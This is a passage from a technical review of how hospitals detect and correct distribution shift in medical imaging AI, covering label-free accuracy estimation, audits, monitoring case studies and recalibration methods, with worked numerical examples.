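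Detecting change depends on keeping the data. At the second UK trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. The researchers could not analyse the images or the products' outputs, so any drift there went unmeasured.

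## Estimating without labels whether a change harms accuracy

After a drift alarm, a hospital needs to know whether its model is making more mistakes. Researchers have tried to estimate this from the new images and the model's outputs, before the true diagnoses arrive.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between changes that a statistical test can detect, those that affect the model's outputs, and those that worsen its performance. A software update might slightly darken the corners of every X-ray, which a test could detect even if the model's scores stayed the same. Another update might raise most pneumonia patients' scores from 0.8 to 0.9, which changes the outputs but improves them. In the Mississauga data, too, the drift alarms went off while the classifier's AUC barely changed.

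### Changes that leave every output the same

A classifier's final layer computes the logits $z$ from the representation $h$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for one output, and $b$ holds constants. If the representation changes by $\delta$, the new logits are

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh + b + W\delta$$

The logits therefore stay the same whenever $W\delta = 0$, that is, whenever $\delta$ is in the null space of $W$. The probabilities and the yes-or-no answers then stay the same too, because both depend only on the logits.

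For example, suppose the representation has two numbers and the model has one output, $z = 2h_1 - h_2 - 3$. An image at (3, 2) has a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73. If a new scanner moves the image to (8, 12), the logit is still 16 − 12 − 3 = 1. If it instead moves the image to (4, 2), the logit rises to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The first move is about 11 times as long as the second, so a drift detector that measures distance would rank it as the larger change, even though only the second move changes the model's output.

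Any direction $v$ can be made harmless by subtracting the part that affects the outputs. If the rows of $W$ are independent, the remainder is

$$v_{\text{null}} = v - W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W v$$

In the example, $v = (1, 0)$ becomes (0.2, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the move from (3, 2) to (8, 12). Real networks have much larger null spaces. A model with 1,024 numbers in its representation and five independent outputs has 1,019 independent directions that leave the outputs unchanged.

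### Testing the monitors on chest X-rays

Badea and colleagues used this argument to test drift monitors on two public DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on X-rays from Stanford and the other on X-rays from Boston. The test images came from the NIH. For each model, they shifted the representations by three amounts within the null space of the whole final layer. No output changed by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

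They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways (ten kinds of change, such as blur and rotation, each at three severities). One monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy to a 64-number summary of the representation, and another applied it to five of the model's logits. Each test compared two groups of 200 images.

| Test | Representation alarms | Output alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
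| Harmless changes to the representation | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered X-rays | 58 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

The representation alarms correctly detected that the harmless changes had altered the representations, but they gave no information about accuracy. The altered X-rays also moved the representations mostly in directions that don't affect the model's five outputs. About 87% of the typical change, measured by squared distance, lay in the null space of those outputs. The other 13% was still far more than the 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction.

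An output monitor can also detect changes that a representation monitor misses. In a follow-up with two other kinds of network, the team added 0.5 or 1 to the logits. The output monitor raised an alarm in all four tests and the Brier score got worse, but the representation monitor raised no alarms.

### Different signals for different kinds of harm

Badea and colleagues then tested how well each signal predicted the size of the harm. They fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image change on one model and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind on the other model. The table divides each signal's prediction error by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a value below 1 means the signal helped.

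| Harm predicted | Shift in average probabilities | Maximum mean discrepancy on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse Brier score | 0.46 | 1.11 |
| Worse calibration error | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Lower AUC | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Lower F1 score | 1.74 | 0.61 |

The shift in average probabilities was the best predictor of damage to the probabilities, but a poor predictor of lost ranking ability. For example, the new machine described earlier halves every score, which worsens the Brier score but leaves AUC unchanged. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters to it before choosing a signal.

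The rankings in the table are less certain than the null-space result. Before the experiment, the team set a minimum average AUC of 0.75, but the two models reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The plan didn't cover this outcome, so the team kept both models, disclosed the decision and made no claims about clinical safety. Stronger classifiers might produce different rankings. The null-space argument is algebraic, so it holds at any accuracy. The two networks in the follow-up exceeded 0.75 and gave the same pattern of alarms.

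Only the Brier analysis was a planned test, and all the image changes were artificial. The harmless changes came from editing representations directly, so no real scanner is known to cause them. A change that is harmless now could become harmful if developers retrain the final layer or use the representation for another task.

### A pathology model on two new scanners

Real scanners can also cause large changes that don't harm accuracy. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a small piece of a tissue image with two descriptions, "tumour" and "normal", and picks the closer one. The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same make of scanner and served as the reference, and the other two each used a different make.

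| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By Mahalanobis distance, the scanner that did no harm caused the larger shift. The confidence index, by contrast, moved in the same direction as AUC at both hospitals. It measures how far the tumour probabilities $p_i$ lie from 0.5:

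$$\text{Index} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|$$

The evidence for the index is limited. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital, but the batches overlapped and all came from the same two scanners. An index that rose or fell at random would match the direction of the change in AUC at both hospitals a quarter of the time. The test sets were also half tumour images and half normal images, unlike most clinical work.

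With two possible answers, the index equals twice the average confidence minus 1. Average confidence therefore fell by only about 3 percentage points on the Hamamatsu scanner, while AUC fell by 0.24. The index correctly showed a decline but would have made a serious loss look small.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its average confidence, meaning the average probability it gives to its chosen answers, equals its accuracy. Average confidence is therefore the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy.

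A second method, difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy measured on older, labelled images and subtracts the fall in average confidence between those images and the new ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a third, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled images above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share above the same threshold.

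Suppose a model gets eight of ten labelled images right, and then receives ten new ones.

| Images | Confidence in each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.836 |
| New | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.58, 0.53 | 0.760 |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 76%. Difference of confidences gives 80% minus 7.6 points, or 72.4%. The thresholded method uses a threshold of 0.70 because eight of the ten labelled images are above it, which matches the model's 80% accuracy. Six of the new images are above 0.70, so the estimate is 60%. The eight labelled images above the threshold don't have to be the eight the model got right, because the method uses only the count.

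A model's average confidence usually overestimates its accuracy after a shift. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explain that a model's probabilities reflect how much the classes overlap in its training data, but not whether the model has seen this type of image before. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports the same overestimation in radar, so the problem isn't limited to photographs and scans.

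### Disagreement and learned error predictors

Developers can also estimate accuracy from how often two models disagree. They train two networks on the same data from different random starting points, then use the share of new images on which the networks disagree as the estimated error rate. If the networks disagree on 15% of the images, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many networks instead of two. Plotting each pair's agreement on new images against its agreement on old ones often gives points close to a straight line. Accuracy on new and old images then tends to follow nearly the same line, so developers can fit the line without new labels and use it to predict accuracy on the new images. They can also check whether the agreement points lie close to a line. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern always holds.

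Developers can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This can be easier than the original task, since the second model may only need to recognise the kinds of image that cause errors. However, the second model must be trained on labelled images, and its predictions may be weak. In the study by Badea and colleagues, the error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images.

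All these methods depend on an assumption that new images can violate.

| Method | Assumption | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The probabilities are still calibrated | A new scanner doubles every logit, so confidence rises but the answers stay the same |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls by as much as average confidence | New images lower accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 3 |
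| Average thresholded confidence | The share of images above the threshold still equals the share of correct answers | A disease absent from training looks like a familiar one, so the model is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Two networks disagree as often as one of them is wrong | Both rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistakes |
| Learned error predictor | The image features that predicted errors before still do | An artefact absent from the predictor's training misleads the main model |

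Garg and colleagues compared the first four methods on photographs. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for a DenseNet-121 calibrated on images like those it trained on. Living-17 is a set of animal photographs. Its "new subgroups" test keeps the categories from training but uses different kinds of animal within them. For example, a model that learned "bear" from some species might be tested on others.

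| New images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

The thresholded method was the most accurate in every row, but an error of 14.5 points is too large for judging whether a medical model is still safe. Garg and colleagues proved that the method works in a simple model where a shortcut becomes less reliable. If the genuine feature also loses its strongest values, as it might when patients have milder disease, the method overestimates accuracy.

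### Why no method works for every shift

Different causes can produce the same new images but different accuracy. Suppose a model flags all hazy chest X-rays, and only those, as pneumonia. Of last year's 1,000 labelled X-rays, 200 were hazy and 800 were clear. The patient had pneumonia in 150 of the hazy cases and 50 of the clear ones, so the model was right on 900. This year, 400 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays are hazy.

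| Possible cause | What stays the same | Accuracy this year |
|---|---|---|
| More patients have hazy lungs, from pneumonia and other conditions alike | The chance that a hazy or clear X-ray means pneumonia, $P(Y \mid X)$ | 86.3% |
| A pneumonia outbreak | How sick and healthy lungs look, $P(X \mid Y)$ | 84.5% |
| A faulty detector adds haze to a quarter of the clear X-rays | Each patient's diagnosis | 72.5% |

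In the first case, the model is still right on 75% of hazy X-rays and 93.75% of clear ones, but the share of hazy X-rays has doubled. In the second case, 75% of sick patients and 6.25% of healthy ones have hazy X-rays, so 49% of patients must now have pneumonia for 40% of the X-rays to be hazy. In the third case, 200 X-rays change from clear to hazy. On average, the model now misclassifies 187.5 patients it used to classify correctly, and correctly classifies 12.5 it used to misclassify.

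In all three cases, the model receives 400 hazy and 600 clear X-rays and gives the same outputs. A method that uses only those images and outputs must therefore give the same estimate each time, and it can't be right in all three. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new images can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new unlabelled images are consistent with a single $P(Y \mid X)$.

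Some methods have explicit assumptions. Importance weighting weights each old labelled image by its type's new frequency divided by its old frequency. Here hazy X-rays count double and clear ones count 0.75, which gives the 86.3% in the first row. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free methods commonly assume a constant $P(Y \mid X)$, and that changes in patients and faults in the data can occur together. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) instead assumes that the images have changed but their labels haven't, which fits ageing hardware and the third row. A hospital can reasonably choose between these assumptions if its maintenance log shows a detector fault, but not from the X-rays alone.

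### Estimating missed disease and false alarms

A method can estimate overall accuracy correctly and still underestimate how many cases of disease a model misses. Suppose a model labels 900 patients healthy with an average confidence of 97%, and 100 diseased with an average confidence of 60%. It is right about 94% of the first group and 87% of the second. Its average confidence across all patients is 93.3%, which matches its true accuracy because the overestimate in the first group cancels the underestimate in the second. But its confidence in the healthy labels implies 27 missed cases, when there are 54.

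Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, estimated the full confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives. If the model labels $n_+$ patients positive and $n_-$ negative, and $\widehat{PPV}$ and $\widehat{NPV}$ are the estimated shares of those labels that are correct, then

$$TP = n_+\,\widehat{PPV}, \qquad FN = n_-\,(1-\widehat{NPV}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

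An existing method estimated the two shares from average confidence, as in the example. Flühmann and colleagues instead set one confidence threshold for positive labels and another for negative labels.

One study trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three public X-ray collections and tested each classifier on all three. Estimates of overall accuracy made without labels were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the others. The two-threshold method did best overall. The method based on average confidence failed badly at estimating how many positive labels were correct.

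The next tests used two artificial shifts. In the first, classifiers learned to rely on white bars at the sides of the image, which matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. As the bars became less reliable, estimated performance fell along with real performance but stayed too high.

In the second, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, and every method performed poorly. The earlier pneumonia classifier, which flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, shows why. When 10% of patients are sick, 47% of its flags and 97.6% of its negative labels are correct. If the share of sick patients doubles to 20% but the software keeps using those figures, it estimates a sensitivity of 86%, although the true value is still 80%. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend also identifying which type of shift has occurred.

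Calibrating each answer separately is another way to deal with errors that cancel out. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) combines this with several measures of confidence in a tool called MOVAL. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, mainly acquisition shifts, the paper reports 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. Flühmann and colleagues found no clear benefit from this kind of calibration on chest X-rays, so a hospital would need to test it on its own model.

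### An alarm for harmful changes only

A hospital may not need an exact accuracy figure if it has an alarm that responds only to harmful changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) builds such an alarm from a learned error predictor. The alarm uses the predictor only to sort images into likely high-error and low-error groups, because a weak predictor can often do this even if it can't estimate the size of each error.

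Suppose 200 of 1,000 labelled images have high error. The predictor flags 175 images, of which 140 have high error and 35 don't, so it wrongly flags 3.5% of all the labelled images. Later, it flags 30% of the new images. If false flags are no more common than before, at least 26.5% of the new images have high error. The predictor's correct flags covered only 14% of the labelled images, so high errors have probably become more common. The system raises an alarm if the gap between 14% and 26.5% exceeds its margins for sampling error. These margins allow for repeated checks, so a hospital could run the test after every image without accumulating false alarms.

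The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false flags don't become more common. Suppose the predictor has learned that a metal implant makes errors likely, and the hospital opens an orthopaedic ward. If the model is accurate on the ward's images, false flags will increase and could cause an alarm. The predictor could also fail to detect a new kind of error, which would then raise no alarm.

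Most of the tests used tables of data, not images. Amoukou and colleagues counted an artificial shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when run on the true errors. Their method caught 83% of these shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, 2% of the method's alarms were false, but it caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

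In one image test, the team gradually gave a classifier more photographs of blond men, on which it performed poorly. The predictor explained only 35% of the variation in error, but the system's estimates stayed fairly close to those based on the true errors.

### Checking a brain-haemorrhage detector with five other models

Many of these methods need the model's probabilities or representations, which commercial products often don't provide. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) needed only yes-or-no answers from a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five models of different designs for the same task and counted how many agreed with the program on each of 2,919 CT studies.

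| | Program right | Program wrong | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

The six systems disagreed on 454 of the program's 592 errors, or 77%. On the other 138, all six gave the same wrong answer, mostly because the bleed was very faint or something else on the scan closely resembled one. Checking whether the systems agree can therefore help a radiologist decide which answers to review first, but the radiologist can't assume an answer is right because all six gave it.

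The value of the extra checks depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of having radiologists review the program's least trusted answers and correct every mistake. When 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the doubtful positive answers improved accuracy on positive answers by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Nearly all the negative answers were already right, so reviewing the doubtful ones improved accuracy by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Real radiologists would miss some mistakes, so the actual gains would be smaller.

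The five models run without labels, but the team trained them on 18,370 labelled studies, and the benefit of more data levelled off only after about 10,000. Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could track agreement over time to detect drift, though they didn't test this. A new scanner that caused the same errors in all six systems would not change agreement.

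## Confirming a loss of accuracy with labels and correcting the model

To confirm that a model has become less accurate, a hospital has to compare the model's recent predictions with correct labels, which can come from radiology reports, patients' later diagnoses or a new review by experts.

### Where labels come from after deployment

| Source | Usual delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Hours to days | The radiologist may have seen the model's answer |
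| Follow-up, such as a biopsy | Weeks to years | Doctors mostly investigate patients whom someone already suspected of having the disease |
| Expert review | Until the hospital can spare an expert | Experts disagree on hard cases and may apply a new standard |

Radiology reports are the easiest source of labels, because software can extract the labels from the text. But the software can't get a label from "no change since Tuesday" without also finding Tuesday's report, and radiologists often leave out findings that don't affect treatment.

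A biopsy is more reliable, but Roschewitz and colleagues note that in breast screening its result isn't available when the model reads the image. Biopsies also leave out patients whose cancer both the model and the radiologist missed. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the model flags 80 of them. A radiologist spots 10 of the other 20, and the last 10 don't get a biopsy. The sensitivity calculated from biopsies is then 80/90, or 89%, when the true figure is 80%. The hospital learns of the missed cancers only when they cause symptoms or appear at the next screening.

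Experts can review images at any time, without seeing the model's answers. But if this year's panel is stricter than the one that labelled the validation images, the model's measured accuracy will change even if its answers don't. Mixing some of the old validation images into each review would reveal this annotation shift.

### How many images an audit needs

Suppose an audit includes 100 patients with a disease, and the model detects 90 of them. The 95% margin of error for its sensitivity is

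$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.059$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital must review about 2,000 randomly chosen images to find 100 diseased ones. At two minutes an image, that takes an expert 67 hours. The 1,900 healthy patients give a more precise figure for specificity, to within about 1.3 points if it is 90%.

An audit of this size can confirm a large drop in sensitivity but would often miss a moderate one. If a hospital compares two such audits, one before a scanner change and one after, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, each audit needs about 680 diseased patients, or 13,600 images.

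Reviewing only the images that the model flagged takes less work, but it can't reveal missed disease. A compromise is to review every flagged image and a sample of the rest. If the model also flags 10% of healthy patients, it flags 280 of the 2,000 images. Reviewing those and a random quarter of the other 1,720 takes 710 reviews, and each missed case in the sample counts as four. The margin of error for sensitivity nearly doubles, to about 11 percentage points, because the sample will contain only two or three missed cases. Sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold usually finds more missed cases, but the sensitivity calculation then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

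### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself. Most outline organs or process images, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic began deploying them in 2019 but only began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024.

The team tracks how often each algorithm runs, how often it crashes, and which scanners, settings and patients its images come from. For four algorithms, it also counts how often radiologists accept a result, reject it or send it for correction. Automated emails report crashes daily, staff check dashboards and control charts weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review that includes users' feedback.

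| What the team noticed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | Someone had changed the label on the MRI images, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm | Staff ran it by hand until they had updated the routing rules |
| Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero | A change to the computer systems had cut off its images | The clinic retired it because another model could do the job |
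| Radiologists' responses to body-composition results jumped | A new user was responding to the wrong algorithm's results | The team improved its training material |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries crashed more often | New CT scanners produced larger images with thinner slices | The team stopped sending it those images and developed a new model |

Before 2024, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them. Cook and colleagues report that specialists took a median of 44 minutes to finish an artery case when the algorithm's outline was missing, compared with 19 minutes when they had it. The algorithm ran for over an hour on some large images before crashing. The paper doesn't report how much money or staff the monitoring required.

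None of these faults was a gradual loss of accuracy, which counts of runs and crashes couldn't reveal. For three algorithms, the clinic gets labels from its ordinary work by saving the outlines that specialists have corrected, and it compares these with the algorithms' originals at the annual review. But a specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline may leave small errors in place, so the comparison probably overstates accuracy.

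### Monitoring across hospitals

Few hospitals have a team like Mayo's, so a shared monitoring service could help. Luis and colleagues tested one such system, FAMOS, at two NHS trusts. It analyses images inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. It processed 898 past chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

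Besides its drift charts, FAMOS recorded how often readers agreed with the two commercial products. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions in three months, and accepted or rejected the product's full list of findings. At one trust, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%, although no individual reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

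The readers at the second trust may have learned when to rely on the products, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. These readers were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical work, while those at the first trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. A hospital that treated accepted answers as correct would have seen the products' apparent accuracy rise by 13 points, even though neither product changed.

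The study shows that the system can run in two hospitals' networks, but not that it can detect a real loss of accuracy. The researchers didn't test any corrections or measure staffing and running costs. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

A hospital can start by comparing the date of the decline with its maintenance log and calculating accuracy separately for each machine. The first pattern it finds may not be the full explanation. At Mayo, the artery algorithm's crashes seemed to come from a new type of CT scanner, but it ran on many images from those scanners without crashing. The annual review found that the crashes depended on image size and slice thickness, so the team could exclude just the images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

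A loss is harder to divide between two causes that occurred together. Suppose a hospital changes both its scanner and the annotator who outlines lesions, and the model's overlap score falls from 80 to 68. The hospital tests all four combinations of scanner and annotator.

| Scanner | Annotator | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80 | 0 |
| New | Old | 74 | 6 |
| Old | New | 77 | 3 |
| New | New | 68 | 12 |

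Changing the scanner costs 6 points if it happens first, but 9 if it happens after the change of annotator. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders. If $L_S$ is the loss from the scanner alone, $L_A$ the loss from the annotator alone and $L_{SA}$ the loss from both, the scanner's share is

$$\phi_S = \frac{1}{2}\left[L_S + (L_{SA} - L_A)\right] = \frac{1}{2}\left[6 + (12 - 3)\right] = 7.5$$

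The annotator's share is 4.5, and the two add up to the full 12 points.

Gordaliza and colleagues used this method in the multiple sclerosis study described earlier, but they had to estimate the mixed combinations from their existing scans by importance weighting. They trained classifiers to tell data from the two settings apart and calculated the weights from the classifiers' outputs. With equal numbers of examples from each setting, an example to which the classifier gives an 80% probability of coming from the new setting gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. This works poorly if the two scanners' images barely overlap, because the old images then can't represent the new ones.

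The study's rough ordering of the two causes is what a working method should find, but the researchers didn't test the method on a loss with known causes. A hospital can get stronger evidence by processing the same raw scans with both versions of the software and asking both annotators to label the same images. It can then measure accuracy for all four combinations of software version and annotator.

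### Choosing a correction

The corrections below are ordered by how much of the model they change, from none to most of it. The more of the model a correction changes, the more a hospital has to retest afterwards.

| Correction | New labels needed to apply it? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the imaging | No | Someone can undo or compensate for the change |
| Move the threshold or recalibrate | Usually | The model still ranks patients well |
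| Align the outputs | No | The model still ranks patients well, and the disease is as common as before |
| Recompute normalisation statistics | No | The change mostly shifted and rescaled the network's features |
| Adapt at test time | Usually not | The model's confident answers are mostly right |
| Retrain | Usually | The new labels are right, and the model keeps its old skills |

Fixing the imaging may require only restoring a label or an export setting, as with the retinal scan described earlier. Ong and colleagues also describe an upgrade to Heyex, an eye-imaging platform, after which exported files differed in resolution and metadata. A clinic can't always reverse such a change, and it wouldn't want to if a new scanner gives doctors better images. Software can make the new images look more like the old ones, but this may help one model and harm another, as with brightening dark photographs.

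### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

Moving the threshold changes which patients the model flags but leaves its probabilities alone. Recalibration changes the probabilities too. A common method takes the logit $z$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled images from the new scanner:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

In the earlier example, a new machine lowered the model's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. Setting $a$ to 1.55 and $b$ to 2.01 restores the original probabilities. If $a$ is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't raise an AUC that has dropped.

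If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital doesn't need to fit anything. It adds the change in the log-odds of disease to every logit:

$$z' = z + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

When the share of patients with pneumonia, $\pi$, rises from 10% to 20%, the log-odds of pneumonia increase by 0.81, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.69. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found problems with calibration and decision rules across 30 medical classification tasks when prevalence changed. It recommends estimating the new prevalence, recalibrating, and then choosing the decision rule again.

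Each scanner may need its own threshold. Setting one worked for the mammography program in Aberdeen after its software change, but calibrating it required thousands of local screenings.

### Aligning the outputs

The method that Roschewitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, unsupervised prediction alignment, needs no labels from the new scanner. It replaces each new score $s$ with the old score of the same rank:

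$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{new}}(s)\right)$$

Here $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the share of new images that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ gives the score with the same share of reference images at or below it. If 0.35 is higher than 90% of scores on the new scanner, and 0.60 is higher than 90% of scores on the old one, then 0.35 becomes 0.60.

The researchers trained a breast-cancer classifier, set its threshold using images from Hologic machines, and tested it on images from three other makes. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

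| Machine | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three machines. On the Siemens and GE machines, it reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so the index barely changed. Alignment also lowered the calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, about the same as on the original machines.

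The method gave good results with about 250 screening cases from a new scanner and stable results with 500, so it can respond quickly. In simulations, it used the previous two weeks of images to realign each scanner separately, and it kept sensitivity and specificity balanced as a new scanner came into service.

### How alignment can hide an outbreak

Alignment makes the new scores match the old distribution, whatever caused the difference. If scores rose because more patients are ill, alignment removes that rise too.

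Take the pneumonia classifier that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and suppose the scores of each group follow bell curves of the same width. An outbreak doubles the share of sick patients from 10% to 20%, while the scanner stays the same. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Sick | Flagged | Sick but missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | 100 | 170 | 20 | 80% |
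| Outbreak, no alignment | 200 | 240 | 40 | 80% |
| Outbreak, with alignment | 200 | 170 | 66 | 67% |

The model was working properly, and alignment made it miss 26 more sick patients. Alignment also kept the number of flags at 170, so a chart of flagged patients would not show the outbreak.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using the same method to detect prevalence shift, so the cause can't be identified from a gap between the two distributions alone. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days so that someone can check whether the patients have changed. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match. In the example, 20% of the reference patients would then be sick, and alignment would leave the scores roughly unchanged.

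### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal features on a standard scale. For a feature value $x$, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's average and variance in the training data, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers the network learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A hospital can replace $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with values from recent images, without labels and without changing anything the network learned.

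Suppose a feature had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a lesion gives it a value of 14, which is 2 standard deviations above average. A new scanner doubles every value, so the lesion now gives 28, which is 9 standard deviations above average under the training statistics. With the new scanner's average of 20 and standard deviation of 4, the lesion is again 2 standard deviations above average.

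Recomputing the statistics fails in the same way as output alignment if the patients have changed instead. If the average rises to 12 because more patients have lesions, and the standard deviation stays at 2, recomputing puts a lesion with a value of 14 only 1 standard deviation above average. Small batches also cause errors, because an average over four images would typically be off by half a standard deviation for a feature with one value per image. Many newer networks, including most image encoders in VLMs, have no stored statistics to replace because they use layer normalisation, which calculates them within each image.

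### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation changes some of the model's learned numbers as new images arrive. One common version adjusts the model to make its answers more confident, by lowering their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy falls as a prediction becomes more confident, from 0.61 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so an update can lower entropy just as well by making the model more confident in a wrong answer. A model that classified every patient as healthy with complete certainty would have the lowest possible entropy. A hospital that updates a model by minimizing entropy would need to limit how far the model can change and keep the original version so it can be restored.

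A small correction can work well when it has even one correct example to learn from. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted a model that controls a simulated robot arm to new camera positions. They rescaled and shifted each of the image encoder's output features:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own multiplier. With one human demonstration per task, this correction raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1% using only about 4,000 adjustable parameters. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder raised it to 90.8%. The model had evidently retained what it had learned about the tasks, and the new viewpoint had mainly displaced its features. A hospital can't assume that its model has learned what it needs to recognize a disease that was absent from the training data.

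### Retraining

Retraining can teach a model things that adjusting its outputs cannot. Ong and colleagues started with a model that outlined the blood-vessel layer behind the retina. Its developers had trained it on healthy eyes, and in eyes with macular degeneration it wrongly included a blister under the retina in that layer. After the team fine-tuned it on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, its outline closely matched the expert's in an example scan. The team published example images but no accuracy figure for a full test set.

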